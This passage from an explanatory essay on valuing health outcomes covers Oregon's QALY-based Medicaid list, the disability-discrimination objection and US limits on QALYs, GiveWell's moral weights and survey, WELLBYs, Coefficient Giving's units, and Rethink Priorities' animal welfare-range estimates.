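| Limited recreation and trouble learning | 0.571 | 25% | 5% |
| Ear pain or trouble hearing | 0.783 | 10% | 3% |
| Perfect health | 1 | 50% | 91% |
| Average quality | | 0.721 | 0.962 |

The second state has a quality of 0.571 because limited recreation lowers it by 0.062 and trouble learning by 0.367. The surgery raises average quality by 0.241. The commission assumed this benefit would last 69 years, for a total gain of 16.63 QALYs. At a cost of $1,500, the score was $90.20 per QALY.

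This score depends more on the practitioners' estimates of the risk of death than on the survey weights. A 15% risk of dying is surprisingly high for an ear infection, and the fall from 15% to 1% accounts for 0.14 of the 0.241. If the surgery had no effect on deaths, it would cost about $215 per QALY, more than twice as much. OTA found that practitioners' estimates sometimes conflicted with published studies, where any existed.

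### How trivial treatments outranked life-saving ones

The commissioners, both doctors and lay members, rejected the 1990 list. *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, by DiPrete and Coffman, two members of the state's staff, reports that the list ranked treatment for crooked teeth caused by thumb-sucking above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. The list also ranked capping a tooth above surgery for appendicitis.

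The formula can do this even when the data are correct. Suppose a dental treatment costs $50 and improves quality of life by 0.05 for ten years. It produces half a QALY, at $100 per QALY. An operation costs $6,000 and saves the life of someone who then lives 40 years at a quality of 0.95. It produces 38 QALYs, at about $158 each. The dental treatment ranks higher because $6,000 would pay for 120 dental treatments, which would produce 60 QALYs.

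Many people would still pay for the operation, because they don't think that enough small improvements to teeth can add up to a life, or because they feel a particular duty to rescue someone who is about to die. A formula that adds up QALYs accounts for neither view. DiPrete and Coffman similarly concluded that the formula could measure the cost of fixing a condition but not how important it was to fix it.

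Bad data also caused some of the trouble, probably much of it. The commission gave every treatment the midpoint of one of 14 cost ranges, and it lumped together patients with very different prospects. *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared the state's lists with cost-effectiveness estimates from the research literature. The 1990 list should have matched those estimates well if the formula had worked, but the correlation was −0.08, which is practically zero. It rose to 0.39 for the 1991 list, which the commission made without the formula. The 1990 list is therefore weak evidence that ranking treatments by cost per QALY gives absurd results, because it was hardly a ranking by cost per QALY.

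### What replaced the formula

For the 1991 list, the commission sorted 709 pairs of conditions and treatments into 17 categories. Treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery came first, followed by maternity care and then treatments that prevent death without full recovery. Infertility services came 15th, and treatments with little or no effect on quality of life came last. The commissioners ranked the categories after public hearings and 47 community meetings, though about two thirds of the people at the meetings worked in health care.

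Within each category, the commission ranked treatments by net benefit, leaving out cost. It then went through the list line by line and moved whatever looked wrong. Staff thought this step had moved about a quarter of the treatments. OTA found that more than half had moved at least 25 places, and almost a quarter had moved at least 100. The survey-based net benefit had surprisingly little influence on the final order. The legislature agreed to pay for the first 587 lines.

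### The federal refusal

Oregon needed federal permission to depart from the usual Medicaid rules. On 3 August 1992 Louis Sullivan, the US health secretary, refused it, citing the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. According to the department's analysis, the list rested in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than a non-disabled person's.

One objection concerned who had answered the survey. The commission had found that people who had experienced a problem thought it less severe than others did, and the department considered the survey results a measure of stereotypes. The department pointed out that replacing the survey's values with a constant 0.5 would move more than 120 treatments at least 30 places, and one treatment 161 places. This is compatible with OTA's finding that the survey had little influence overall, since those treatments made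 up only about a sixth of the list.

The department also objected to ranking treatments by how far they restored health and independence. This objection would have applied even if every respondent had been disabled. Patients' own ratings might have halved the weight for using a wheelchair, but with any weight above zero, a treatment gets less credit for saving people who go on to use a wheelchair.

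Oregon's list gave disabled patients the same priority as anyone else when they fell ill with something unrelated to their disability. A woman with paraplegia and appendicitis had the same claim to an operation as anyone else with appendicitis. But the list disadvantaged people who needed treatments after which survivors remain disabled. It put treatment for bacterial meningitis, which often leaves lasting damage, in the third category instead of the first.

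The department also objected to particular lines. Liver transplants for cirrhosis were at line 366, which was covered, but those for cirrhosis caused by alcoholism were at line 690, which was not. The department regarded alcoholism as a disability and saw no medical reason for the difference.

Bodenheimer calls the grounds for the refusal "somewhat questionable" and reports that some in Oregon suspected President George Bush, facing an election, did not want to become known for rationing. Bush may have had that motive, but it has no bearing on whether the legal argument was right.

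### The list without the survey

The commission revised the list without the survey data. DiPrete and Coffman say that federal officials would accept only two objective factors, whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs. Under those criteria, only a low cost could raise the ranking of a treatment that restores sight. The commissioners used their own judgement to account for what the two factors left out, which brought many of the public's values back into the list. Bodenheimer reports that 85% of the items on the new list ranked almost the same as before.

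The Clinton administration approved the plan on 19 March 1993, and the list took effect on 1 February 1994, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritized List Overview*. Within three years, Oregon's Medicaid program had grown by more than 100,000 people. Complaints about rationing died down, partly because the treatments below the funding line accounted for only about 10% of medical spending.

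The list was also less strict than it looked. The state paid most patients' health plans a fixed sum per person, reduced by 10% to allow for the uncovered treatments, but the plans could still pay for those treatments themselves. One plan paid $75,000 for chemotherapy and a bone marrow transplant for a nine-year-old with a brain tumour, although the treatment was unproven and ranked below the cutoff for coverage.

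In 2006 the commission went back to a formula. It scored each treatment's effects on healthy life, suffering and other people, among other things, then multiplied the total by the treatment's effectiveness, how often patients needed it, and a weight for its category. The category weight was 100 for maternity and newborn care, 75 for managing chronic disease, 40 for treating fatal conditions and 20 for treating non-fatal ones. A treatment for a fatal condition therefore scored twice as much as one for a non-fatal condition if they were equal on everything else. These weights are exchange rates too, but they came from the commissioners instead of a survey.

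Federal officials have since moved to end Oregon's use of the list, for reasons that go beyond disability. Since 2012 they have not let the state cut benefits by moving the line, according to the Oregon Health Authority. They have also ended Oregon's exemption from the general Medicaid rules on how much of each service a state must provide. Under the authority's phase-out plan, the state must stop using the list by 1 January 2027. In January 2026, according to a letter from the authority to legislators, the federal government confirmed that Oregon can no longer approve or refuse a treatment because of its rank. Oregon Medicaid will instead cover every medically necessary service in the categories that federal law makes mandatory, and list what it does and does not cover in the optional ones.

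### The discrimination argument

The argument that succeeded against Oregon in 1992 later shaped US federal law. It resembles Arnesen and Nord's objection to the DALY and applies to one use of quality weights in particular.

Suppose a drug costs $800,000 and gives a patient ten more years of life. If the patient spends those years in full health, the drug produces ten QALYs at $80,000 each. If the patient has a lasting disability that puts quality of life at 0.6, the same ten years count as six QALYs, at about $133,000 each. A payer with a limit of $100,000 per QALY would buy the drug for the first patient and refuse it for the second, although both would gain ten years.

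Payers rarely sort individual patients like this. The problem is more likely to arise with a drug for a disease that disables everyone who has it, such as muscular dystrophy. If the drug prolongs life without removing the disability, each added year counts for less than a year added by a drug for a disease that isn't disabling.

The argument does not apply to treatments that prevent or cure a disability. Those treatments would have no measured benefit without the weights, as Essink-Bot and colleagues had told Arnesen and Nord.

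### Federal limits on QALYs

Congress first restricted the use of QALYs in the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The act bars Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and some disabled people, from using cost per QALY as a threshold for coverage or payment. The ban extends to any similar measure that "discounts the value of a life because of an individual's disability". It would plausibly cover cost per DALY averted if an analyst counted a disabled person's extra years at less than full value.

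| Measure | What it restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act, 2010 | QALY thresholds in Medicare and in a federally funded research institute | Law |
| Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | How Medicare uses research on treatments when it negotiates drug prices | Law |
| Disability rule, 2024 | Use of such measures by organisations that receive federal health funds | Took effect in July 2024 |
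| House bill to extend the ban, 2023–24 | QALY-based prices and thresholds in all federal health programmes, including Medicaid | Passed the House, lapsed in the Senate |
| Bills of 2025–26 | Similar extensions | Lapse unless enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027 |

The 2022 law let Medicare negotiate the prices of some drugs for the first time. Negotiators may compare a drug with its alternatives, but not in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable than extending someone else's. This restriction protects more groups than the 2010 threshold ban, which mentions only disability.

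The health department's 2024 rule, issued under a 1973 disability law, the Rehabilitation Act, covers many more organisations. Because they receive federal money, state Medicaid programmes and most hospitals may not deny or limit care using a measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability". The rule does not name QALYs, and researchers may still calculate them. Texas and 16 other states sued in September 2024 to overturn the rule, mostly because of its other provisions.

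The House of Representatives passed the wider ban in February 2024 by 211 votes to 208. Supporters of the ban see the present restrictions as incomplete because they do not mention QALYs in every programme. Opponents worried, among other things, that its vague wording about similar measures would make it harder to negotiate drug prices. In the same year, Oregon enacted SB 1508, the bill Terdal had supported. It restricts the use of QALYs in ranking treatments.

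These provisions rule out one way of calculating the value of a treatment and leave the payer to find another. None of them sets a new rate for trading length of life against quality of life.

### Trade-offs without weights

Defenders of QALYs reply that a payer who drops the weights still trades longer lives against better ones, without writing down the rate. A published weight at least gives deaf people a number to challenge. If a committee doesn't publish its reasons, they may never learn how little weight it gave their hearing.

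Oregon's history gives this reply some support. After federal officials made the commission remove the survey, most treatments kept almost the same rank, but the ranking depended more on the commissioners' judgement. Anyone who had objected to the survey's 0.373 for using a wheelchair could no longer find the figure that replaced it.

The reply does not defeat the discrimination argument, because a government can accept that it must ration care and still forbid some reasons for refusing it. Few people would say that a ban on rationing by race hides a trade-off that should be public. People disagree about whether quality of life after treatment is more like race, which should not affect the decision, or more like the number of years a patient will gain, which most people think matters. Publishing the weights makes this question easier to debate but does not settle it.

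### Equal value of life years gained

One repair keeps quality weights for improvements in health but counts added years of life equally. Erik Nord and colleagues suggested an early version in 1999, the same year that he and Arnesen criticized the GBD method. Since 2018, the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an independent body that assesses US drug prices, has published a version called the equal value of life years gained (evLYG) alongside its QALY results.

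The evLYG treats the years a patient would have lived anyway as a QALY does, so it counts pain relief or restored movement in those years. It gives every year that a treatment adds the same value, whatever the patient's health. The institute sets that value at about 0.85, the average quality of life in the general population, but a value of 1 makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

This example compares one treatment for people in full health with three treatments for patients who would live another five years at a quality of 0.5 without treatment.

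| Treatment | QALYs gained | evLYG |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more years in full health, for someone already in full health | 10 | 10 |
| Ten more years at 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Ten more years at 0.9, with no change in the first five | 9 | 10 |
| No more years, but the first five at 0.9 | 2 | 2 |

The first two rows show that, with the repair, ten more years count the same for a disabled patient as for anyone else. The last row shows that improving a patient's existing years still has value.

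The third row shows the evLYG's drawback. A treatment that adds ten years at 0.9 gets the same score as one that adds ten years at 0.5, although nearly every patient would prefer the first. If the first costs more, a payer who uses only the evLYG has no reason to pay the difference. The same problem arises with the blind man whom a hospital saves from death for a year and also cures. The evLYG gives 1 instead of the inflated total of 1.6, but it would also give 1 if the hospital left him blind.

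The evLYG can even favour a treatment that patients would turn down. Suppose people who will otherwise die at once can have either six years in full health or ten years in a state they themselves value at 0.5. They would choose the six years, because they regard the ten as equivalent to only five in full health. The QALY also ranks the six years higher, by 6 to 5, but the evLYG ranks the ten years higher, by 10 to 6.

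## GiveWell: a funder that sets its own moral weights

US law limits how public payers can trade longer lives against better ones, but a private funder can choose its own rates. GiveWell publishes its rates, which it calls moral weights. They give the value of outcomes such as preventing a death or raising someone's income. (Elsewhere the term means how much a being's welfare counts relative to that of other beings.) According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, the organisation directed $427 million in the year to January 2026. It expects its 2026 grants to approach or exceed $1 billion.

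### From DALYs to the staff median

In 2008 GiveWell preferred to leave major value judgements to its donors. It hoped to find the best programmes under several definitions of value instead of adopting the DALY. But comparing malaria nets with cash grants requires an exchange rate between health and income, which DALYs do not provide.

GiveWell (2020) also objected that DALYs give stillbirths no weight and that some disability weights might conflict with its own views. Another problem was that DALYs always favour saving whoever has the most years left, although many people would rather save an older child than a newborn.

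By 2017 GiveWell was asking its staff for their own values. It ran its cost-effectiveness model with each person's weights and took the median of the results. Using the median limited the influence of any one employee with extreme views, but the median could still shift a lot when a few people joined or left, which made the results hard for charities to predict. The median result for nets could also come from one employee and the median for deworming from another, so the final ranking might not match anyone's values.

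In early 2019, GiveWell's staff weights were 48 for preventing a child's death and 85 for preventing an adult's, where 1 is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year.

GiveWell (2017) tested how much its staff's values mattered by replacing them with more conventional ones, which counted a young child's death as 37 DALYs and an adult's as 30. Malaria nets went from about three times as cost-effective as cash to about four times. Antiretroviral therapy for HIV, which mainly extends adult lives, went from twice as cost-effective as cash to half as cost-effective. GiveWell did not recommend an HIV charity at the time, so the change did not affect its list of recommended charities.

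### The survey in Ghana and Kenya

GiveWell's staff knew little about living on a few hundred dollars a year and found almost no research on how people in sub-Saharan Africa trade money against the risk of death. So GiveWell paid IDinsight, a research organisation, to ask people there. On the grant page, *IDinsight — Beneficiary Preferences Survey (2019)*, staff recorded a 35% chance that the research would lead at least four staff members to change a main weight by 25% or more.

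*Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 1,820 adults from poor households in two areas of each country. IDinsight interviewed them between May and September 2019. Their households lived on roughly $300 a year per person, and 44% of the adults could read and write.

In some questions, respondents imagined a disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and a medicine that would cut the risk to 15 in 1,000. They then stated the most they would pay for the medicine, in instalments, for themselves and for one of their children.

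GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) shows how these answers became weights. People would pay an average of $204 to cut a young child's (under five) risk of death by 5 in 1,000. If 200 people each pay that much, they can expect to save one life for about $40,800. Doubling a typical cash aid recipient's consumption for a year costs $286, so a young child's life is worth about 143 doublings.

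In other questions, respondents chose between programmes for their community. For example, one programme saved six young children and gave $1,000 each to five families, while the other saved five and gave $1,000 each to ten. If a respondent kept choosing to save the extra child, the interviewer raised the number of cash grants, up to 10,000. The researchers estimated the exchange rate that best fitted everyone's choices.

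| Source of the weights | Death under age five | Death at five or older |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, 2019 | 48 | 85 |
| Survey, paying for medicine | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, choosing programmes | 318 | 167 |

Both methods produced a higher weight on saving lives, relative to income, than the staff had set. They also reversed the order of the age groups. GiveWell had thought respondents might put adults first because families depend on them, but respondents put young children first.

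### Refusals, small risks and negative lives

When choosing between programmes, 38% of respondents always chose to save the extra child rather than give families cash, even when the grants totalled $10 million. Another 8% always chose the cash. Some of those who refused to trade cited the sanctity of life. Others may have worried about seeming callous to the interviewer.

The refusals had a large effect on the estimate. The result was about $201,000 per child's life in Ghana, where 52% refused, and $14,500 in Kenya, where 24% refused. Dividing these by $286 gives weights of about 702 and 51, and the Kenyan weight is close to what GiveWell's staff had chosen. The standard errors in both countries were several times larger than the estimates, so neither figure is reliable.

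A median would have been less sensitive to the refusals. About half of the people who switched did so at $30,000 or less. These people and the 8% who always chose cash make up about 35% of the sample, so the median respondent valued a child's life at more than $30,000, which corresponds to a weight of about 105. This holds whether the people who refused would have switched at $20 million or never.

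IDinsight tried again in 2025, with pilots in Kenya and India. Its researchers gave people time to think, asked them to explain the questions back, and tested payment schemes meant to reward honest answers. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that none of this made the answers more consistent, and that about a quarter of respondents still refused to give up a child's life for any number of cash grants. When the choice was between cash and access to family planning for a young woman, nearly everyone refused. Because the refusals persisted, it is less likely that people were simply confused. IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power* reports that many of those who refused cited moral principles.

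The questions about medicine avoided the refusals but required people to understand small risks. At first, only 34% said that a risk of 1 in 100 is larger than 2 in 1,000, though most got it right after an explanation. The main estimates excluded the 37% of respondents who failed other checks of understanding. Even among those who passed, people first offered a risk reduction twice as large would pay only 48% more than people first offered the smaller one.

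In an earlier pilot, making the vaccine 30 times as effective only doubled what people would pay, which implies a value of life one fifteenth as high. The weight of 143 therefore depends heavily on the reduction of 5 in 1,000, which the researchers chose to make their results comparable with other studies.

The strangest results came from a third exercise, in which respondents chose between saving people of different ages. With a young child's life set at 1, the model's estimates were 0.11 for a life between 19 and 40 and −0.71 for a life over 40. Taken literally, the negative value means that saving people over 40 makes a programme worse, which hardly anyone could believe. When the same respondents said what they would pay for medicine, they valued their own lives at more than 80% of a young child's. The model assumed that everyone had the same preferences and that a programme's value rose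 in proportion to the number of lives it saved. The negative value probably reflects those assumptions more than the views of Ghanaians or Kenyans.

### The present weights

In November 2019 GiveWell provisionally set the value of preventing a death at 100, for children and adults alike. It cited the survey and other arguments for giving health more weight. IDinsight credits the survey with moving money towards health charities, but GiveWell reported at the time that the new weights had no major effect on how it divided funds that year.

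The single value of 100 applied equally to newborns and four-year-olds. The survey could not supply separate values, because it included no questions about newborns and its results for single years of age were erratic, with seven- and eight-year-olds valued far above children of six or nine. In 2020 GiveWell asked roughly 70 of its largest donors whom they would rather save. It then drew a curve of values by age, giving 60% of the weight to the donors' answers, 30% to years of life lost and 10% to the values of one employee who had been near the staff median.

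GiveWell also used years of life lost as a proxy for the survey responses about age, because the two looked broadly similar. Those responses therefore do not directly shape the curve. The respondents mainly influenced the average level of 100, which sets the value of lives relative to income.

GiveWell (2025) lists the current values on a page last updated in July 2025. The weights by age date from 2020.

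| Outcome | Moral weight |
|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 |
| Preventing one year lived with disability (YLD) | 2.3 |
| Preventing the death of a newborn | 84 |
| Preventing a death at age one to four | 127 |
| Preventing a death at age five to nine | 134 |
| Preventing a death at age 40 | 86 |
| Preventing a death over age 80 | 12 |

GiveWell gets the 2.3 by dividing the value of preventing a death at each age from ten upwards by the years of life remaining, and averaging the results. It usually takes the severity of an illness from the GBD. Moderate depression has a disability weight of 0.396, so preventing a year of it is worth 0.396 × 2.3, or 0.91, slightly less than doubling a very poor person's consumption for a year. An error in a disability weight therefore carries over into GiveWell's estimates, although its staff check some of the weights against other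 evidence.

### Preventing malaria or giving cash

GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* roughly estimates that $10,000 could either prevent two children from dying of malaria or double the consumption of about 15 very poor people for a year. The table shows the value of both outcomes under the staff's 2019 weights and under the current weight for a child aged one to four.

| Weights | Two deaths prevented | 15 people's consumption doubled | Ratio |
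|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, 2019 | 96 | 15 | 6.4 |
| Current | 254 | 15 | 17 |

Preventing malaria ranks above giving cash under both sets of moral weights. Cash would rank higher only if a child's life were worth fewer than 7.5 doublings of consumption. The estimate for cash leaves out benefits to neighbours and to health, but even multiplying it by four would give only 60 doublings.

People's behaviour implies a much lower value of life than the survey does. GiveWell's 2017 report cites a study by Michael Kremer and colleagues of how far rural Kenyans would walk for cleaner water. The study put the value of preventing a child's death at no more than $769, which is less than three doublings at $286 each. At that value, cash transfers would be more cost-effective than malaria prevention. GiveWell gives such studies limited weight because people may not know how well clean water or preventive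 medicine works. That doubt is reasonable, but the survey also has serious problems, and the two methods' estimates differ by a factor of about 50.

The choice of weights also matters more when the income programme is better than cash. GiveWell gives the example of a life-saving programme ten times as cost-effective as cash and an income programme six times as cost-effective. Doubling the value of income raises the income programme's figure from 6 to 12. It also raises the life-saving programme's figure from 10 to 12, because children who survive and develop well tend to earn more as adults. The two programmes then tie, and any further increase would put the income programme ahead.

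### Precision, and averaging people who disagree

GiveWell chose the round number 100 in 2019 partly to signal how imprecise it was. A year later, its weights for malaria deaths were 116.9 for children under five and 83.1 for everyone else. In 2021 the weight for everyone else fell to 73.2 because newer data changed the estimated ages at which people die of malaria. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, from the decimals that GiveWell was confident about the value of a life.

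Like the defenders of QALYs, GiveWell replies that the trade-off is unavoidable and that published weights are open to challenge. Donors can use its online tool to recalculate its main recommendations with their own values. GiveWell also admits that its approach is not satisfactory and rests on "a number of ad hoc projects and practical adjustments". In 2019 it tested other plausible weights and found that they would not greatly change how it divided funds between charities. This finding is the best answer to the charge of false precision, but it covers only the charities GiveWell was then considering.

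GiveWell also tries to avoid large changes from year to year so that charities can plan. A commenter on *Measuring good better*, a forum post about how funders compare outcomes, worried that this would keep the weights close to a poor starting point because they depend so heavily on the donor survey.

A compromise between people who disagree in principle may represent none of their views. Someone who thinks no amount of money is worth a child's life rejects the trade-off behind GiveWell's weight, rather than setting that weight very high. If a mean includes such people, their answers either dominate it or make it depend on the highest amount the interviewer offered. A median counts them the same as someone who would switch at a slightly above-average amount.

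In September 2025 GiveWell tried an alternative to averaging. GiveWell (2025) announced up to $10 million for programmes that raise incomes, which it would judge as if a life were worth about 50 doublings of income instead of 100. The money was for programmes that donors who value income twice as highly as GiveWell does would consider as good as its usual grants. By GiveWell's standard weights, some of these grants could do half as much good per dollar as its other grants.

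This gives a minority view its own budget without changing the main weights. The budget is small compared with the $397 million GiveWell directed in 2024. In a podcast episode recorded in May 2026, GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, said that the organisation had no particular advantage in answering such philosophical questions and wanted to serve donors whose moral views differed from its own.

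New evidence has changed the case for cash grants more than the new exchange rate has. GiveDirectly is a charity that gives poor households about $1,000 each. In late 2024 GiveWell raised its estimate of the charity's cost-effectiveness to three or four times the earlier figure, after studies found that the grants reduced infant deaths and helped neighbouring businesses. But GiveWell's *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty* (2026) reports that GiveDirectly's main programme still fell short of the lower bar for income programmes.

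GiveWell's unit of value is a doubling of consumption. It assumes that a doubling is worth the same to everyone, so going from $300 to $600 a year counts the same as going from $3,000 to $6,000. In *GiveWell's Moral Weights Underweight the Value of Transfers to the Poor* (2022), Ethan Ligon and Trevor Woolley argue that this assumption undervalues giving money to the poorest. If the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of consumption, for example, the first doubling is worth ten times the second. GiveWell gave the paper a prize in a contest for criticism of its work, but its 2025 weights still use doublings.

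### The value of a newborn

GiveWell gives a newborn's death 63% of the weight it gives a five-year-old's. Valued at 2.3 per year, the 86 DALYs that GBD 2010 assigned to an infant's death would come to 198, more than twice the 84 that GiveWell assigns to a newborn's death.

The lower figure comes largely from donors, most of them men, who had little knowledge of the families concerned. The sample included too few women to tell whether they would have answered differently. GiveWell defends using the donors' answers because they covered the ages it most needed to distinguish, and because it found a gradual rise in value around birth more plausible than a sudden jump. It gives a stillbirth a month before term a weight of 33.4. GiveWell said in 2020 that it was least certain about these early ages and might revisit the weights if a grant depended on them.

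Under these weights, a disability can count for more than a death, as it can on the gradual scale of Jamison and colleagues. Before any discounting, a newborn's 80 years with a condition weighted at 0.5 count for 0.5 × 80 × 2.3, or 92, while the newborn's death counts for 84. GiveWell left children under ten out of the calculation of the 2.3 because their deaths count for less per remaining year than adults' deaths do. Including them would have lowered the value of a year of illness, but leaving them out makes the newborn's disability count for more than the newborn's death.

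A physician who had seen parents grieve for years asked GiveWell whether the weights covered their suffering. GiveWell answered that it does not model grief separately, although people may consider it when they say whom they would save. The donors' answers may therefore combine the baby's loss with the parents' in unknown proportions.

### Life satisfaction as the common unit

The Happier Lives Institute wants to replace much of this with people's reports of how their lives are going. Its *Estimating moral weights* (2020) proposes the WELLBY, or well-being-adjusted life year, which is usually a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction, on a 0 to 10 scale, for one year. If doubled income raises satisfaction by 0.3 points and recovery from depression raises it by 1.5, the recovery is worth five times as much. This method doesn't require anyone to judge a description of an illness they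 have never had. The institute used it to value doubled consumption and the prevention of a young child's death, and also considered how bereavement affects the family.

Death is harder to place on this scale because surveys can't measure the satisfaction of people who have died. Researchers must decide which score is no better than being dead. If a child would have lived 60 more years at a satisfaction of 5, the loss is 300 WELLBYs when that neutral score is 0, but only 120 when it is 3. The method also doesn't settle philosophers' disagreement about how much a very young child loses by dying. It gives firmer evidence on income and illness but still needs a judgement to compare either with death, much as the GBD needed its anchor.

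GiveWell tested the approach in 2023 on StrongMinds, a psychotherapy charity. It estimated that StrongMinds produced 17 WELLBYs per $1,000, compared with 70 for malaria nets. GiveWell concluded that StrongMinds was less cost-effective than its top charities, but said that life satisfaction deserved more study and that using it for every outcome could lead to different weights. The figure for nets must depend heavily on the neutral score, since much of their benefit comes from preventing deaths.

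### How Coefficient Giving values health and income

Coefficient Giving, the large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, starts from economic research instead of its own survey. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* defines the funder's unit as the benefit of giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Like GiveWell, the funder assumes that a given percentage rise in income is worth the same to everyone, so a dollar for someone who earns $500 counts as 100 units. It measures health in DALYs and values each healthy year at 100,000 units, the same as raising 200 people's incomes by 1%.

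In GiveWell's unit, Coefficient Giving values a healthy year at about 2.9 doublings of income, close to GiveWell's 2.3. This similarity is weak evidence that either rate is right, because Coefficient Giving deliberately stayed near GiveWell's values and took the survey in Ghana and Kenya into account.

Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute pointed out another limit of the method in *A philosophical review of Open Philanthropy’s Cause Prioritisation Framework* (2022). In practice, the framework compares just two outcomes, higher income and longer life.

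Coefficient Giving values a healthy year at 100,000 units. Most of the studies it reviewed found that people would give up between six months' and ten years' income for one more healthy year, which is 25,000 to 500,000 units. Coefficient Giving's bar for a grant is about 2,000 units of benefit per dollar, or roughly one healthy year for every $50.

One of its grants shows how much the choice within that range can matter. Coefficient Giving estimated that spending $350,000 on a cheap scanner for lead in paint would save about 23,000 healthy years, or about 6,500 units per dollar. At 25,000 units per healthy year, the return would be about 1,640 units per dollar, and the grant would fall below the bar. But the same change would reduce the estimated returns on all of Coefficient Giving's health grants, so the funder would probably have to lower the bar too. Programmes that raise incomes would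 then compare better with health programmes.

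## From people to animals and digital minds: converting welfare into DALYs

Coefficient Giving also pays for campaigns to improve the lives of farmed animals, but its units of health and income cannot measure what a hen gains from leaving a cage. As Fischer explained in *How to Express Improvements in Animal Welfare in DALYs-averted* (2023), the funder has therefore kept separate budgets for animals and people. This approach still requires deciding how large each budget should be.

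The research organisation Rethink Priorities has tried to work out an explicit conversion rate. In its Moral Weight Project, which ran from May 2021 to February 2023 (Fischer, *New Open Access Book*), the philosopher Bob Fischer and his colleagues estimated how much welfare 11 farmed species can gain or lose compared with humans, so that funders could measure the benefits of helping animals in DALYs.

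### Asking people what animals are worth

The project could have surveyed the public, as the GBD did. Rethink Priorities' *How to measure capacity for welfare and moral status* reviewed earlier attempts. In two online surveys, the median respondents considered these numbers of animals as valuable as one human:

| Animal | First survey (50 people) | Second survey (263 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 35 | 5 |
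| Chickens | 500 | 25 |
| Lobsters | 4,000 | 60 |

Rethink Priorities then surveyed 490 people to find out why the results differed so much. Many valued every animal as highly as a human, and many others thought no number of animals could equal one human. The rest gave values that ranged from near equality to quadrillions of animals per human. An average of these answers would be as hard to interpret as the average from GiveWell's survey in Ghana and Kenya.

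The philosopher Shelly Kagan suggests asking how much of your own life you would give up for an extra lifetime as a fly. A human life lasts about 28,000 days, so anyone who would not give up even one day puts the welfare in a fly's life below one ten-thousandth of that in a person's. But a person might give up a year to live as a sparrow because they would love to fly, which is not evidence of how a sparrow feels. People also favour large, furry animals with big eyes, which could bias their answers.

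A British method, set out in *Provision of a method for the economic valuation of animal welfare benefits* (2025), still relies on the public. It scores farm animals' welfare from 0 to 100 and values improvements at the price food shoppers say they would pay. A ministry can use it to estimate what a reform is worth to shoppers, but not what it is worth to the animals. The estimate would rise if shoppers became richer, even if the reform helped the animals no more than before.

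### Four assumptions and ninety traits

Rethink Priorities looked for evidence about the animals themselves. Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* sets out four assumptions:

- Utilitarianism: people ought to produce as much welfare as they can.
- Hedonism: only experiences that feel good or bad affect welfare.
- Valence symmetry: a pleasure and a pain of equal intensity change welfare by equal amounts.
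- Unitarianism: equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them.

Under these assumptions, a unit of welfare matters equally in a hen and a person, but a hen may have fewer units to gain or lose. An individual's welfare range is the distance between the best and worst states it can be in at one time. Multiplying the range by lifespan gives the total welfare possible in a life, which the project calls the animal's moral weight. An analyst valuing a year in a better barn needs only the range, not the lifespan.

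Nobody can directly measure how intense a hen's pain is, so the researchers started from theories of what pleasure and pain do. These feelings may mark things as good or bad, help an animal choose between options, or help it learn. On any of these theories, the intensity of the feelings could depend on how complex an animal's thinking and decisions are and how rich its emotions are. The researchers searched the literature for more than 90 traits that might indicate this, including parental care, having a concept of oneself, and reversal learning, which is the ability to drop a rewarded habit and switch to another behaviour.

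The researchers judged whether each species probably had each trait, probably lacked it, or had been studied too little to tell. They built several models to turn these judgements into welfare ranges and ran simulations to combine the results.

They then made two adjustments. First, they corrected for the possibility that some animals may fit more experience into each second than humans do, since some can see a light flickering at speeds where humans see a steady glow. They applied only part of this correction because they put a 70% chance on there being morally important differences of this kind, and a 40% chance on flicker vision roughly tracking them. Second, they reduced each estimate to allow for the chance that the animal feels nothing. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* gives median probabilities of sentience of 0.33 for salmon, 0.22 for black soldier flies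 and 0.04 for silkworms.

### The estimates and their revision

Fischer (2023) published the results that January in *Rethink Priorities’ Welfare Range Estimates*. The table shows eight of the 11 species, with the human range set at 1. The means come from the technical document, whose medians differ slightly from the published ones.

| Species | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
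| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 | 0.484 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | 0.326 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 | 0.175 |
| Bees | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 | 0.148 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 | 0.136 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 | 0.190 |
| Black soldier flies | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 | 0.044 |
| Silkworms | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 | 0.018 |

The top of the range for chickens is more than 400 times the bottom. The top of the GBD 2010 interval for moderate depression was twice the bottom, which was wide for a disability weight. That interval also covered 95% of simulated values, while these ranges cover only 90%.

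For shrimp, the mean estimate is about six times the median because a few simulations gave very high values. A utilitarian who wants to do the most good on average should use the mean, but the published table shows only percentiles. An analyst who uses the table's median will value shrimp at about a sixth of the mean implied by the project's assumptions.

Fischer was more confident about rough comparisons. If hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, he thought it 65% likely that the vertebrates' welfare ranges were within a factor of ten of the human range. He thought it 60% likely that the invertebrates' ranges were within a factor of 100 of those of the nonhuman vertebrates.

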